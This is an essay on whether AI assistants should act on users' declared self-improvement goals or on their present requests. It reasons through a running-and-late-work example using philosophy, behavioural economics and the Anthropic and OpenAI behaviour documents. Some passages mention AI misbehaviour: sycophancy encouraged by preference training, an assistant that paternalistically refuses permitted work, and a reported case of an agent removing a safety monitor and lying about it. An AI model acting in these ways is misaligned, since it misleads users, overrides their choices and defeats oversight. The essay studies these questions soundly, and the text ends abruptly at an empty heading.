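# Should AI assistants pursue the self-improvement goals their users declare?

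## What it means to pursue a user's self-improvement goal

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks requested in ordinary language. Many assistants can draw on earlier conversations, and some can also act on a person's calendar, email and files. A person can therefore tell an assistant about a goal for her own life one month and ask for something that conflicts with it in another. The companies that build assistants have to decide whether the assistant should act on the goal, act on the request, or set both aside and do what is good for her.

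Suppose a user tells her assistant in January that she wants to run three times a week and stop working after eight in the evening, but doesn't ask it to hold her to these goals. At nine one night in March, she asks it to cancel the next day's run and help her finish a report. A declared goal is an aim for their own life or character that a user has told the assistant they hold, so her January aims are declared goals. What she asks for in March is her present request.

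Working at nine breaks the second goal, but cancelling one run may not break the first, since she may have enough days left in the week to fit in three. The assistant also may not know when the report is due, how she slept last night, or whether she still cares about what she said in January.

### Four things the assistant could serve

An assistant built to serve her declared goals would treat work as over for the evening. It might point out that it is past eight, offer to set aside an hour for the report in the morning, and move the run to Saturday instead of cancelling it. A stricter version would decline to open the report. An assistant that served her present request would cancel the run and start on the report without mentioning the goals she declared in January.

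Her wellbeing is harder to act on, because the right answer depends on facts about her life. If she could lose her job over the report, finishing it tonight may do her more good than a run after a night of worry. If this is her fifth late night in a row, stopping may do her more good, whether or not she ever mentioned eight o'clock. An assistant that served her wellbeing might conclude that running makes her miserable and suggest something else. It would treat her declared goals only as evidence, and sometimes poor evidence, of what makes her life go well.

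The assistant could also serve her ability to choose for herself by making sure she has the relevant facts in view, and then doing what she decides. In March, it might briefly remind her that she had wanted to stop at eight and ask whether she would rather move the run than cancel it. If she says no, it cancels the run and gets on with the report. On a single evening this looks much like serving the present request with a reminder attached, but over a year the two could diverge. She may become less practised at noticing her own habits if the assistant fills every request at once, though she may come to depend on reminders if it gives them every night.

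Most requests don't raise this problem. If she had asked for a training plan in January, the assistant would have written one under any of the four aims.

### What she wants, and how anyone could tell

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, and they call this a revealed preference. If a user said in January that she wanted to run but has cancelled four of her last six runs, her revealed preference is for something other than running. But perhaps she was tired each time and had a deadline the next day. The same record could belong to someone who wants to run and keeps failing to.

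A reflective preference is one that a person holds after thinking it over and endorses having. The example doesn't show that her January resolution came from reflection or that her March preference came from impulse. She may have made the resolution in a burst of New Year enthusiasm, without considering her workload, and then spent a whole afternoon in March weighing the report against the run. The assistant could ask her which preference she had thought through, but the question might change her mind.

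Subjective wellbeing is how people rate their own lives and feelings, which researchers measure by questionnaire or by repeated prompts during the day. It is narrower than what is good for a user, since someone might think that good health benefits her even if her ratings never change. An assistant normally doesn't have these ratings, only her messages, perhaps her calendar, and whatever it can guess from them.

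### Why training favours the answer people like now

Developers shape an assistant's answers partly through preference training, which means training a model to produce the answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. In a common version, the model writes two answers to the same message and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such picks to fit a second model, called a reward model, which scores answers. A standard assumption is that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores, so an answer that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the assistant until its answers score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Raters judge the answers without knowing how they affect the user later. Suppose that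 in one answer the assistant cheerfully cancels the run and improves the report, while in the other it brings up eight o'clock. The first may well look more helpful to a rater, who doesn't see how she slept or how many runs she had missed by June. A developer can tell raters to consider the longer term, but they will have to guess what happens to her. This is one reason why preference training can encourage sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not justify, given because it pleases the user.

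### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in training and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like. The document lists what Claude should attend to when someone asks for help: the person's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing, and the unstated standards they would expect an answer to meet.

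Askell and colleagues use "final goals" to mean the objectives behind a request, rather than personal goals like the January resolutions. A programmer who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. The final goal behind the March request is a finished report. The run and the eight o'clock rule matter mainly as part of the user's wellbeing. Claude is told to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good.

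The passage closest to self-improvement is about reliance on Claude. Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can simply supply it. This changes if they have told Claude that they want to build their own skills. If the user had said in January that she wanted to become a better writer, Claude would have a reason in March to comment on her draft instead of finishing it for her. Her actual goals are about exercise and working hours, so the passage applies to them only by analogy.

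The constitution is clearer about who decides. It says users have a right to make decisions about matters "within their own life and purview". If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should still try to fix the bug that way. By the same reasoning, Claude should help with the report in March, perhaps after mentioning the time. The constitution also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and says Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

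The assistant also has to judge how often to make the remark. The constitution treats "enabling unhealthy patterns" as corrosive and moralizing as disrespectful, and the two concerns could conflict if the user stays up late night after night. On the first night, a reminder about eight o'clock is considerate. By the twentieth, another reminder may be nagging, but saying nothing may enable the habit. Anthropic deliberately gives no rule for this because it generally prefers to cultivate the model's judgment, even though this makes the model somewhat less predictable.

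The answer may also depend on the product she is using. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust its default behaviour within Anthropic's limits. A coaching app could presumably instruct it to press her about the run, while an office tool could confine it to work, so her running never comes up.

### What OpenAI asks of GPT

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a new version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company made the change because models that take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as the wording of an instruction. It organised the new version around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

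The foundation is faithfulness, which OpenAI explains as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The value of human agency asks GPT to leave people better able to grasp their situation and run their own lives. Under care, OpenAI includes paying attention to the circumstances of anyone affected, keeping to social and professional norms, and working reliably. These values don't settle the March case, because the run and the report both matter to her.

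*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes at length a more direct passage from the Spec. OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own and risks paternalism. GPT, as OpenAI now calls the model, should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think more deliberately. In one example, which is close to the March evening, a person might see on reflection that the choice that feels harder in the moment "better serves their deeper commitments". GPT can raise this and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

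That fairly clearly allows GPT to mention the eight o'clock rule and ask about moving the run, but not to withhold help with the report on the ground that she would thank it later. Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people who are about to do something foolish and then letting them do it. He also complains that many of the new examples have answers so obvious that they teach the model little about hard cases. The Spec's other example here, an angry email that the sender might regret, is arguably one of these, but it's much less obvious that anyone should regret finishing a report.

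OpenAI has also written rules for memory, which matter because the January conversation may reach the model only as a stored note. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, describes them. GPT should not bring up context merely because it is available. It should weigh how useful the context is against the risk that it is outdated or misread. It should distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred. It should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. Preferences that GPT infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority.

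Under these rules, the runner's pattern of cancelled runs cannot outweigh what she explicitly asks for, and one cancellation in March is no reason to delete the running goal from memory. The goal carries more weight than a guess because she stated it, but it is two months old. Under a privacy rule, information that suits a private reply may be out of place in a message to someone else, so if GPT drafts a note to her manager about the report, it should probably leave out her resolution about evenings.

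She might instead have phrased the January goal as an instruction, such as "don't let me work after eight." In an earlier version of the Spec, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions by source, with its own fixed rules first, then its system messages, the app's developer, and the user. When two instructions at the same level conflicted, the later one replaced the earlier one. Both of hers come from the user, so the March instruction would replace the January one. Mowshowitz finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version. On that reading, a user who wants an assistant to refuse her at nine o'clock can't get that simply by asking in January.

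OpenAI has a broader reason for keeping the model out of the decision. It argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The argument is about society, but something similar applies to how one person spends their evenings, because a company that decided when its users should stop working would be deciding for a very large number of people at once.

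On the March evening, the two developers' approaches are nearly the same. Both would have the assistant say something if it seems useful, then help. Anthropic treats wellbeing as a separate consideration, which leaves Claude somewhat more room to raise a worry that the user has never mentioned. OpenAI relies more on what she would think after reflection.

These documents state what the companies intend, but they don't show how the models behave. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as it did in the October 2025 version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the new Spec came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. That failure of honesty and oversight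 is very different from the case of the cancelled run. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) is closer to the runner's case. It analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI undermines people's own judgment about their beliefs, values or actions, and found that the potential for this appears to be increasing.

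## The case for acting on the goals people declare

On the March evening, both developers would have the assistant mention eight o'clock and then help with the report. Supporters of acting on declared goals will say that this gives too little weight to the resolutions the user made in January. Those resolutions are her considered judgment of how she wants to live, while her request at nine may come from little more than an urge to finish a task. If so, an assistant that simply does as she asks is helping her act on impulse against her own judgment. Its developer can't easily defend this as respect for her choices, because the resolutions were her choices too.

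### Wanting one desire to win

The best-known version of this idea comes from a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which argues that what makes someone a person is having desires about their own desires. Course notes from Pomona College set out his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as to stay at the desk tonight. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire, such as wishing one felt like running. A person's will is whichever first-order desire moves her to act.

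Frankfurt also described a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving for a drug, so as to understand them, but does not want to take the drug. When someone does want a particular desire to lead them to act, Frankfurt called this a second-order volition, and he thought that having such volitions was essential to being a person.

Frankfurt compared two addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants the craving not to move him, so when he takes it he can say that a force other than his own made him do it. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may also have conflicting desires, but he has never considered which he wants to prevail. Handing over the drug satisfies a craving in both men, but it also defeats something the unwilling addict wants for himself.

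If the user's January resolution was a second-order volition, she wanted her desire to run to beat her desire to keep working. An assistant that looks only at present requests cannot take this into account, and in effect it treats every user as a wanton, someone who doesn't care which of her desires wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* ties the value of governing oneself to not being "at war with" oneself, and a user who wants to want to run but keeps cancelling her runs has a small conflict of this kind.

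Frankfurt's account gives less support to an assistant that forces the user to act on her goal. He thought a person exercises freedom of the will by bringing her will into line with her second-order volitions herself, and that she could feel she lacked this freedom if the two matched only by luck. An assistant that refused to open the report might get her out for a run, but the match would be the assistant's doing. A reminder that leads her to close the laptop herself fits his account much better.

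In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson raised a well-known objection to the theory when he asked why higher-order desires, which are only more desires, should have any special claim to speak for a person. If a third-order desire has to back the second-order one, there is no obvious place to stop, and Watson thought it arbitrary to end the series by announcing a decisive commitment. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of commitment had been "terribly obscure". Scanlon finds that Frankfurt's later papers put more weight on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with a desire. A resolution the user made grudgingly, after a remark from her sister, is still a desire about her desires, but she may not stand behind it. The case for acting on a declared goal is strong only where the goal is also a reflective preference.

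### Better off, as judged by themselves

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein turn a similar idea into a test for people who design choices. They defend small changes, such as reminders and default settings, that steer people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The test is whether these changes "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

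Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a GPS device. The driver picks the destination, and the device finds a better route than she would have found alone. Sunstein calls this paternalism about means and defends it, although he uses "paternalism" broadly, since a driver who switches on the GPS has consented to its help. He gives two examples of people who are glad afterwards that they were nudged. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Edna thinks her university's retirement plan is a great idea but never gets around to joining until the university starts to enrol its staff automatically.

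Luke never asked for the messages, but by Sunstein's standard they are justified because he already wanted to take the medicines. The March user is in much the same position, because she declared a goal without asking the assistant to hold her to it. By this standard, her goal is enough to justify a reminder, provided that she really has the goal and the reminder helps.

Another group of Sunstein's cases involves self-control problems. In one example, Ted smokes but wishes he didn't, and he quits after the government puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets. Sunstein describes Ted as both a planner with second-order preferences and a doer with first-order ones, and says the pictures help the planner. If Ted welcomes the pictures both before and after he quits, they pass the test.

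The economist Sugden, a critic of *Nudge*, accepted that cases like Ted's pass but guessed that people don't commonly admit to a self-control problem. He also doubts that people contain a rational inner self whose preferences a nudge could serve. Sunstein asked about 200 people on an online work platform whether they had some self-control issue, and 70% agreed while 22% disagreed. This is fairly weak evidence, because he first told them that many people believe they have such an issue, and only 15% agreed strongly. People who admit to a problem also may not want software to help with it.

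The standard gives less guidance when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines that Mary would like a cheap, basic health plan if that were her default, and would also like an expensive, comprehensive plan if that were her default. Nobody can use her contentment to choose between the defaults, and Sunstein concedes that someone then has to look at her welfare directly. The same could happen with an assistant. If it suggested running in January and the user agreed, her being glad in June would prove little, since she might have been just as glad about swimming. The assistant has a stronger reason to pursue a goal that she brought to the conversation herself.

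In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) extends the argument to AI, suggesting that AI "choice engines" could preserve people's autonomy while helping them overcome biases that harm their future selves. Economists have a simple model of this harm.

### Why the same person plans the run and skips it

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin described a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They argued that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that when 1 April arrived, most people would put the work off and accept the extra hour. They called this pattern present-biased preferences.

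The usual economic model can't produce it. That model multiplies the value of anything one period away by a discount factor δ (delta), anything two periods away by δ², and so on. A person who discounts like this is impatient but consistent, because the passing of time doesn't change how she ranks two dates. The beta-delta model adds one more number:

value now = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how good or bad the present period is, u₁ is the same measure for the next period, and β (beta) is between 0 and 1. If β is 1, this is the usual model. If β is lower, the value of every future period shrinks by the same extra proportion, while the value of the present stays the same.

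Suppose a run takes effort that the user values at −6 and later brings benefits she values at 8, with β = 0.6 and δ = 1. The day before, both the effort and the benefits are in the future, so the run is worth 0.6 × (8 − 6) = 1.2, and she plans it. On the day, the effort is immediate and counts in full, so the run is worth 0.6 × 8 − 6 = −1.2. She skips it, because skipping is worth 0. She has learned nothing new about running, and the same formula describes her preferences on both days.

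On the day, she discounts the benefits to 4.8, so she will go if the effort falls below that. An assistant could act on her goal without refusing her anything by offering a shorter run that takes less effort, provided that it keeps most of the benefit.

But why should the planner's judgement count for more than that of the woman at her desk? O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that judging welfare is a problem in principle when a person disagrees with herself over time. They prefer what they call the long-run perspective, meaning what she would wish now, if fully informed, about her future behaviour. They also note that some outcomes are better from all of a person's vantage points, and her running plan is an example. On the evening of the first of the week's three runs, that run is worth −1.2 to her and each of the later two is worth 1.2, so the three together are worth 1.2. Even at the moment of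 temptation, she would rather keep the whole plan than drop it. This holds on any evening with at least two more runs ahead. She would most like to skip tonight's run and do all the others, but she will feel the same way on each of the other evenings.

Probably the best argument for giving a declared goal more weight than a single request is that the goal can cover a whole pattern of behavior. A user who makes a January resolution about her evenings is deciding about all of them, while each later request concerns only one. By granting each request without considering the others, an assistant could help her to an outcome that, on every evening of the year, she thinks is worse than keeping the resolution.

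Much then depends on whether she foresees this. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they expect their later preferences to match their present ones, and sophisticated if they foresee the change. A naive runner cancels tonight because she believes she will go tomorrow, and she can believe this every day. They show that when an activity's burdens come before its benefits, even a very small present bias can severely harm naive people, because they keep putting the activity off, whereas sophisticated people lose only a little. A sophisticated runner may want to limit her own options. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* finds this motive in a model of saving, where it can lead people to value assets that they can't sell quickly. Such assets are an example of a commitment device.

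Researchers still use the model to design help of this kind. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) studies a person who works through a network of tasks towards a goal and may give up on the way because the next step seems to take too much effort for the discounted reward. A teacher or a software designer can change the network so that she finishes. The paper assumes that she should finish, which an assistant can't always assume.

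The assistant can't infer β from a cancelled run, because the user would send the same message if she had a good reason to skip it. Suppose she slept badly, and the burden of running is 9 instead of 6. Then the run is worth 0.6 × (8 − 9) = −0.6 even when she considers it a day ahead, so skipping it is sensible.

### How a well-meaning feed can leave people worse off

Users of a content feed, such as a stream of short videos, often say they want to scroll less. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) set out to explain how a feed could disappoint them even if the company behind it cared only about their happiness. They begin with a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. A kind host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

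In their model, the user is two decision-makers. System 2 looks ahead and weighs things up, while system 1 reacts to whatever is on the screen. While the user is still interested, each item gives system 2 an average value v but takes time that would be worth W to her elsewhere. After each item, she still wants more with probability q, so on average she wants 1/(1 − q) items.

She doesn't always leave when she is done. There is a probability p that an item appeals to system 1, and if it does she moves straight on to the next one. System 2 gets to decide only when an item fails to hook her in this way. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". It adds an average of p/(1 − p) items to the end of her visit, and each of these costs her W and gives her nothing. Putting the two stretches together gives:

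items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

She uses System 2 to decide whether to open the app. She knows how her visits tend to go, and she opens it only if the second sum is positive. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants five items. As the content becomes more moreish, her visits change as follows.

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items per visit | Value to her |
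|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| above 0.83 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

The company can see the middle column but not the one on the right. It tests two versions of the feed and keeps the one that people stay on longer, because it assumes that people stay where they are happy. After several rounds, visits are 80% longer and worth 80% less to her. After one more change of this sort she deletes the app, and anyone who has only the usage figures probably won't understand why.

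Better content could have produced the same figures. If the company had left p at 0 and made the feed interesting for longer, so that she wanted nine items, her visits would also have grown from five items to nine, and their value from 5 to 9. You can't tell the two cases apart by the length of her visits.

It would also be wrong to remove everything that is hard to stop reading. The paper also considers content that becomes more enjoyable as it becomes harder to put down. With the same numbers, but with v rising from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, her visits are worth most when p is about 0.55. She then reads about six items and gets a value of 6.5, more than she got from content that never hooked her. A company that kept lengthening her visits would push p to about 0.9, where she reads more than 14 items and gets no overall value from them.

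A declared goal can give the company the information it lacks. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing the answer with how much they do spend, since the gap indicates how moreish the content is. They warn against just minimising the time people regret, because someone who never opens the app has no regrets about it. They also discuss prompts to take a break, which give someone who is only hooked a chance to leave without stopping someone who is still interested. In March, a remark about eight o'clock could likewise interrupt the user long enough for her to decide.

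The model is not based on data from real users, and it leaves out habits that build up over time. It also assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, so it can't be used to prove that they are. An assistant also differs from a feed because the user normally has to write the next message. In an extended version of the model, having to choose the next item interrupts system 1, although previews of the options can trigger it again. An assistant that ends every answer with three tempting follow-up questions may therefore be closer to a feed than one that just answers.

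### Goals that people declare to please others

This case assumes that people would endorse the goals they declare, but they may declare them for other reasons. The user may have told her assistant that she wants to run because her colleagues run, or because it sounded better than saying she wanted more television. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) points out that the way a system asks for preferences strongly influences the answers. The paper illustrates the problem with a meeting at an imaginary technology company, where one executive proposes to minimise the regret that users feel when they carefully review their past activity. A colleague replies that people don't want to live like saints, and that it is disrespectful to override someone's present desires for the sake of inferred "ideal" ones.

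The charge of disrespect has less force against acting on declared goals, because the assistant doesn't have to infer them, but people can still misdescribe themselves. Plenty of people would like to love running, just as Frankfurt's doctor would like to feel a craving for a drug without wanting to take it. The assistant could check by asking the user whether she wants it to object when she tries to cancel a run. This question is about which desire she wants to act on, and someone who only liked the sound of the goal may well say no.

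The assistant could also ask the user to rank her goals. People can easily declare half a dozen goals in January, but they learn more about what they want if they have to say which they would give up first. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which prompting people to reflect on trade-offs led to more stable and revealing statements of their preferences. But stable statements aren't necessarily sincere, since a person can repeat her parents' ambitions for decades.

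An assistant may help more if it asks what a goal is for. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) separges short-term wants from practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values, and a person can hold all of these at once. If a user runs for her health, the assistant could suggest swimming when her knee hurts. If she runs because it is the only time she sees a friend, swimming alone would not give her that time. A goal can also be genuine when it pleases someone else. She may have decided, after careful thought, that keeping her friend company is worth going out on three cold evenings a week.

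Researchers can avoid this difficulty in a test by deciding what the imaginary user truly wants. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. A language model wrote out each scenario in detail, under instructions to present the goal as the user's genuine objective and to give the AI adviser a matching aim. This is a reasonable test of whether an adviser gives in to the immediate preference, but it can't show whether the adviser would notice that a goal was never genuine.

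### Goals that go out of date

A user can sincerely declare a goal and later stop wanting it. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that people's higher-level goals can change significantly over months of use, as they grow older and their circumstances and even personalities change. Training methods and tests that assume fixed preferences are then no longer suitable. An assistant that remembered a user's resolutions for three years could end up pursuing goals the user no longer has.

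An assistant could start by dating each goal. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a system that applies people's explicit requests to a recommendation feed, says that a deployable version needs expiry dates, deletion and a way for users to correct what it has stored. The same precautions would suit self-improvement goals, but the expiry date would have to vary from goal to goal. "Stop working after eight until the baby sleeps through the night" expires when the baby does so, while a recovering alcoholic may want an assistant to remember the goal of staying sober indefinitely.

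The assistant can also ask again, but the beta-delta model implies that her answer will depend on when it asks, so whoever chooses the time may also determine the answer. If it asks at nine in the evening, when the run's effort of 6 is immediate, she is likely to sound as if she has lost interest in running. If it asks on Sunday about the week ahead, she is likely to recommit. Lyngs and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask whether a user's real preference is her most recent answer or an average over the last week or year.

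A defender of declared goals can reply that the assistant should ask about a goal at different times and compare the answers. If the user endorses running on most days and rejects it only when a run is due, present bias is a likely explanation, and the goal deserves some weight against a last-minute request to cancel. If she is also lukewarm when no run is due, she has probably changed her mind. If she tells the assistant one night to forget about running altogether, it could cancel that night's run without argument and ask her at the weekend whether she meant for good. If she says yes, it should delete the goal.

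## The case for acting on what people choose in the moment

A user's last-minute request to cancel a run may be better evidence of what she wants than what she says at other times. An assistant that asks her about running on several different days, and weighs her answers against the request, still assumes the request is what needs explaining. When she made her resolution in January, she had no report due and didn't have to give anything up that day. At nine o'clock in March, whatever she decides will mean lost sleep or an awkward morning with her manager, so she has a reason to get it right.

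She also knows things in March that she couldn't have known in January. She has learned how it feels to run after a long day, and she can see how much of the report is left. The assistant has only a calendar, a stored note and whatever she has typed that evening. If it overrides her on that basis, it assumes an authority she never gave it, because she told it her goals but didn't ask it to enforce them.

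Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, shows how easily an adviser can slip into this. He quotes a passage from *Nudge* in which Thaler and Sunstein argue from the US obesity rate that Americans can't all be choosing the best diet. They infer a mistake in people's reasoning from a result they consider bad, without identifying the mistake. Sugden then imagines Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and thinks throughout that he is eating sensibly. An expert may know better, but Bill isn't fighting temptation, so nobody can say he wanted a nudge. An assistant reasons the same way if it finds its user at her desk at nine and concludes that her willpower has failed, when she may simply think the report matters more tonight.

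### What a choice reveals

In the formal theory of revealed preference, someone prefers x to y if she picks x when she could have had y. Her choices must be consistent, which usually means they satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference: if she ever picks x over y, she never picks y when x is also on offer. The time of day, the wording of the question and the order of the options should therefore not change which one she picks.

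*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Others were given a mug and asked at what prices they would sell it, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could go home with the same things. It's hard to think of a good reason for the difference, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

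In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to keep choice as the standard even when choices conflict. They reject the usual view that choices matter because they reveal a person's true objectives, and suggest that choices should guide us "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". So they ask how much a planner can learn from the choices that do agree, rather than looking for a hidden preference behind the two mug prices.

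### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions. These are features of the setting, such as the time of the choice or the default, that may affect what she picks but shouldn't count in judging how well off she is. Let C(X, d) be whatever she would pick from a set of options X under condition d. Then x is better than y, written x P* y, when:

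for every X that contains both x and y, and every d, y is not in C(X, d)

Under this rule, x is better than y only if she never picks y when she could have had x. They prove that the resulting ranking has no cycles, and that it never places an option she would pick in a setting that counts below another option available there. Any other rule with this second property ranks fewer pairs of options.

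Now let x be an evening off and y an evening spent on the report. In the morning she would pick x, and at nine she picks y. She picks each when she could have had the other, so the rule ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of reversal. Some people would trust the earlier choice because she made it at a safe distance from temptation, while others would trust the later one because she can properly appreciate what is at stake only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

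Bernheim and Rangel think she can't settle it by choosing which of her choices should count. She would have to make that choice before nine, as far ahead of the evening as her morning choice, so it can't show that distance improves her judgment. If she tells the assistant at breakfast to ignore what she says at night, she gives it more evidence of what she wants at breakfast.

They do allow that some choices should be discounted. If she picks the report because she thinks it is due tomorrow, when it is due on Thursday, she has misunderstood her options. They compare such cases to American visitors in Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road. The assistant has good reason to tell her the correct deadline, and if she then stops work, her informed choice replaces the uninformed one. But caring more about the report at night than she did at breakfast doesn't mean she has misunderstood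 anything.

The rule is especially weak on long-term goals. In the beta-delta model, a plan beats an alternative only if it still comes out ahead when its benefits are multiplied by β × δ for every period of delay, while the alternative gets the milder discount the user actually applies. If a period is one day, β is 0.95 and δ is close to 1, a benefit 30 days away counts for about 21% of its value (0.95³⁰). Bernheim and Rangel accept that the rule might help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement, and getting fit probably falls somewhere in between.

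They also try ignoring decisions that a person makes step by step and counting only those that settle a whole plan at once. In their model of spending over a lifetime, the best plan is then the one she prefers at the start. This result favors her earlier self partly by default, because nobody can choose their past, and so nobody can observe how much her later selves would care about what came before. The rule therefore has to allow for every possibility.

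### No purer self to consult

Most economists who want to correct people's choices have been more ambitious than this. Infante and colleagues call these economists' method preference purification. The economist treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen with full information, attention, intelligence and self-control, and tries to satisfy those preferences. OpenAI's advice that GPT consider what a user would want on reflection comes fairly close to the first two steps.

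Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. They imagine Joe, who is more likely to take the cream cake if the cafeteria puts it at the front. They then give him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and ask whether the cake's position would stop mattering to him. It might still matter, because Joe can reason perfectly and have no fixed view about cake until he sees it. If so, an adviser who corrects all his errors won't find a settled preference.

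They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two suppliers sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive tariff, we can safely say she would rather have paid less. We have no similar way to tell whether someone has made a mistake in choosing between a mug and money, or between a report and an evening off.

Supporters of declared goals could reply that they don't need an inner agent, since the user told them what she wanted, but they would still have to explain why her plans should outrank her choices in the moment. Plans, even those made a week ahead, can also depend on how people feel when they make them. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy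 than those who chose just after lunch, even when the snacks would arrive at the same hour.

People can underrate tiredness when they plan, just as they can underrate health when they act. In January, rested after a holiday, the user may have underestimated how hard it would be to run after work. If so, she would cancel in March even without present bias, because the plan itself was a mistake. Her plans for April may show whether this happened. If she misjudged the effort, she will probably plan fewer runs, whereas someone with present bias may well plan three a week again. An assistant that always sides with the plan could miss this difference.

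In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, Sugden goes further and treats a continuing person as made up of the selves who act at each moment. On this view, the user who made a resolution was one of those selves and has no special claim to govern the others.

Sunstein replies that in many cases people have a preference before anyone nudges them. He describes Meredith, who wants to lose weight and sometimes picks lighter meals once restaurants print the calories on their menus. We can see that the labels help her without reconstructing a hidden self. He adds that a nudge often changes what biased or uninformed people do without affecting anyone else, which suggests that it corrects errors. He grants that some nudges create the preference they satisfy, as with Mary's health plans, but says that even then a plan she disliked would fail his test.

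In his reply to Sunstein, Sugden accepts Sunstein's argument for people who have a clear preference but forget it or lack information. He denies, however, that people's judgments become stable once someone has nudged them. In one of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation after his doctor emphasizes what he could lose by refusing. Sugden imagines Thomas reading about the risks on a medical website shortly before the operation and wishing he had said no. Whether Thomas thinks he is better off depends on when you ask him. Similarly, a user whose assistant talked her into stopping work at eight might be grateful at breakfast but annoyed later, when her manager asks for the report.

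Sunstein's reply is convincing if she still wants her evenings back and has lost track of the time. If she remembers the eight o'clock rule and has decided to break it, Sugden's argument is stronger, and only she can say which is the case.

### Valuing her options

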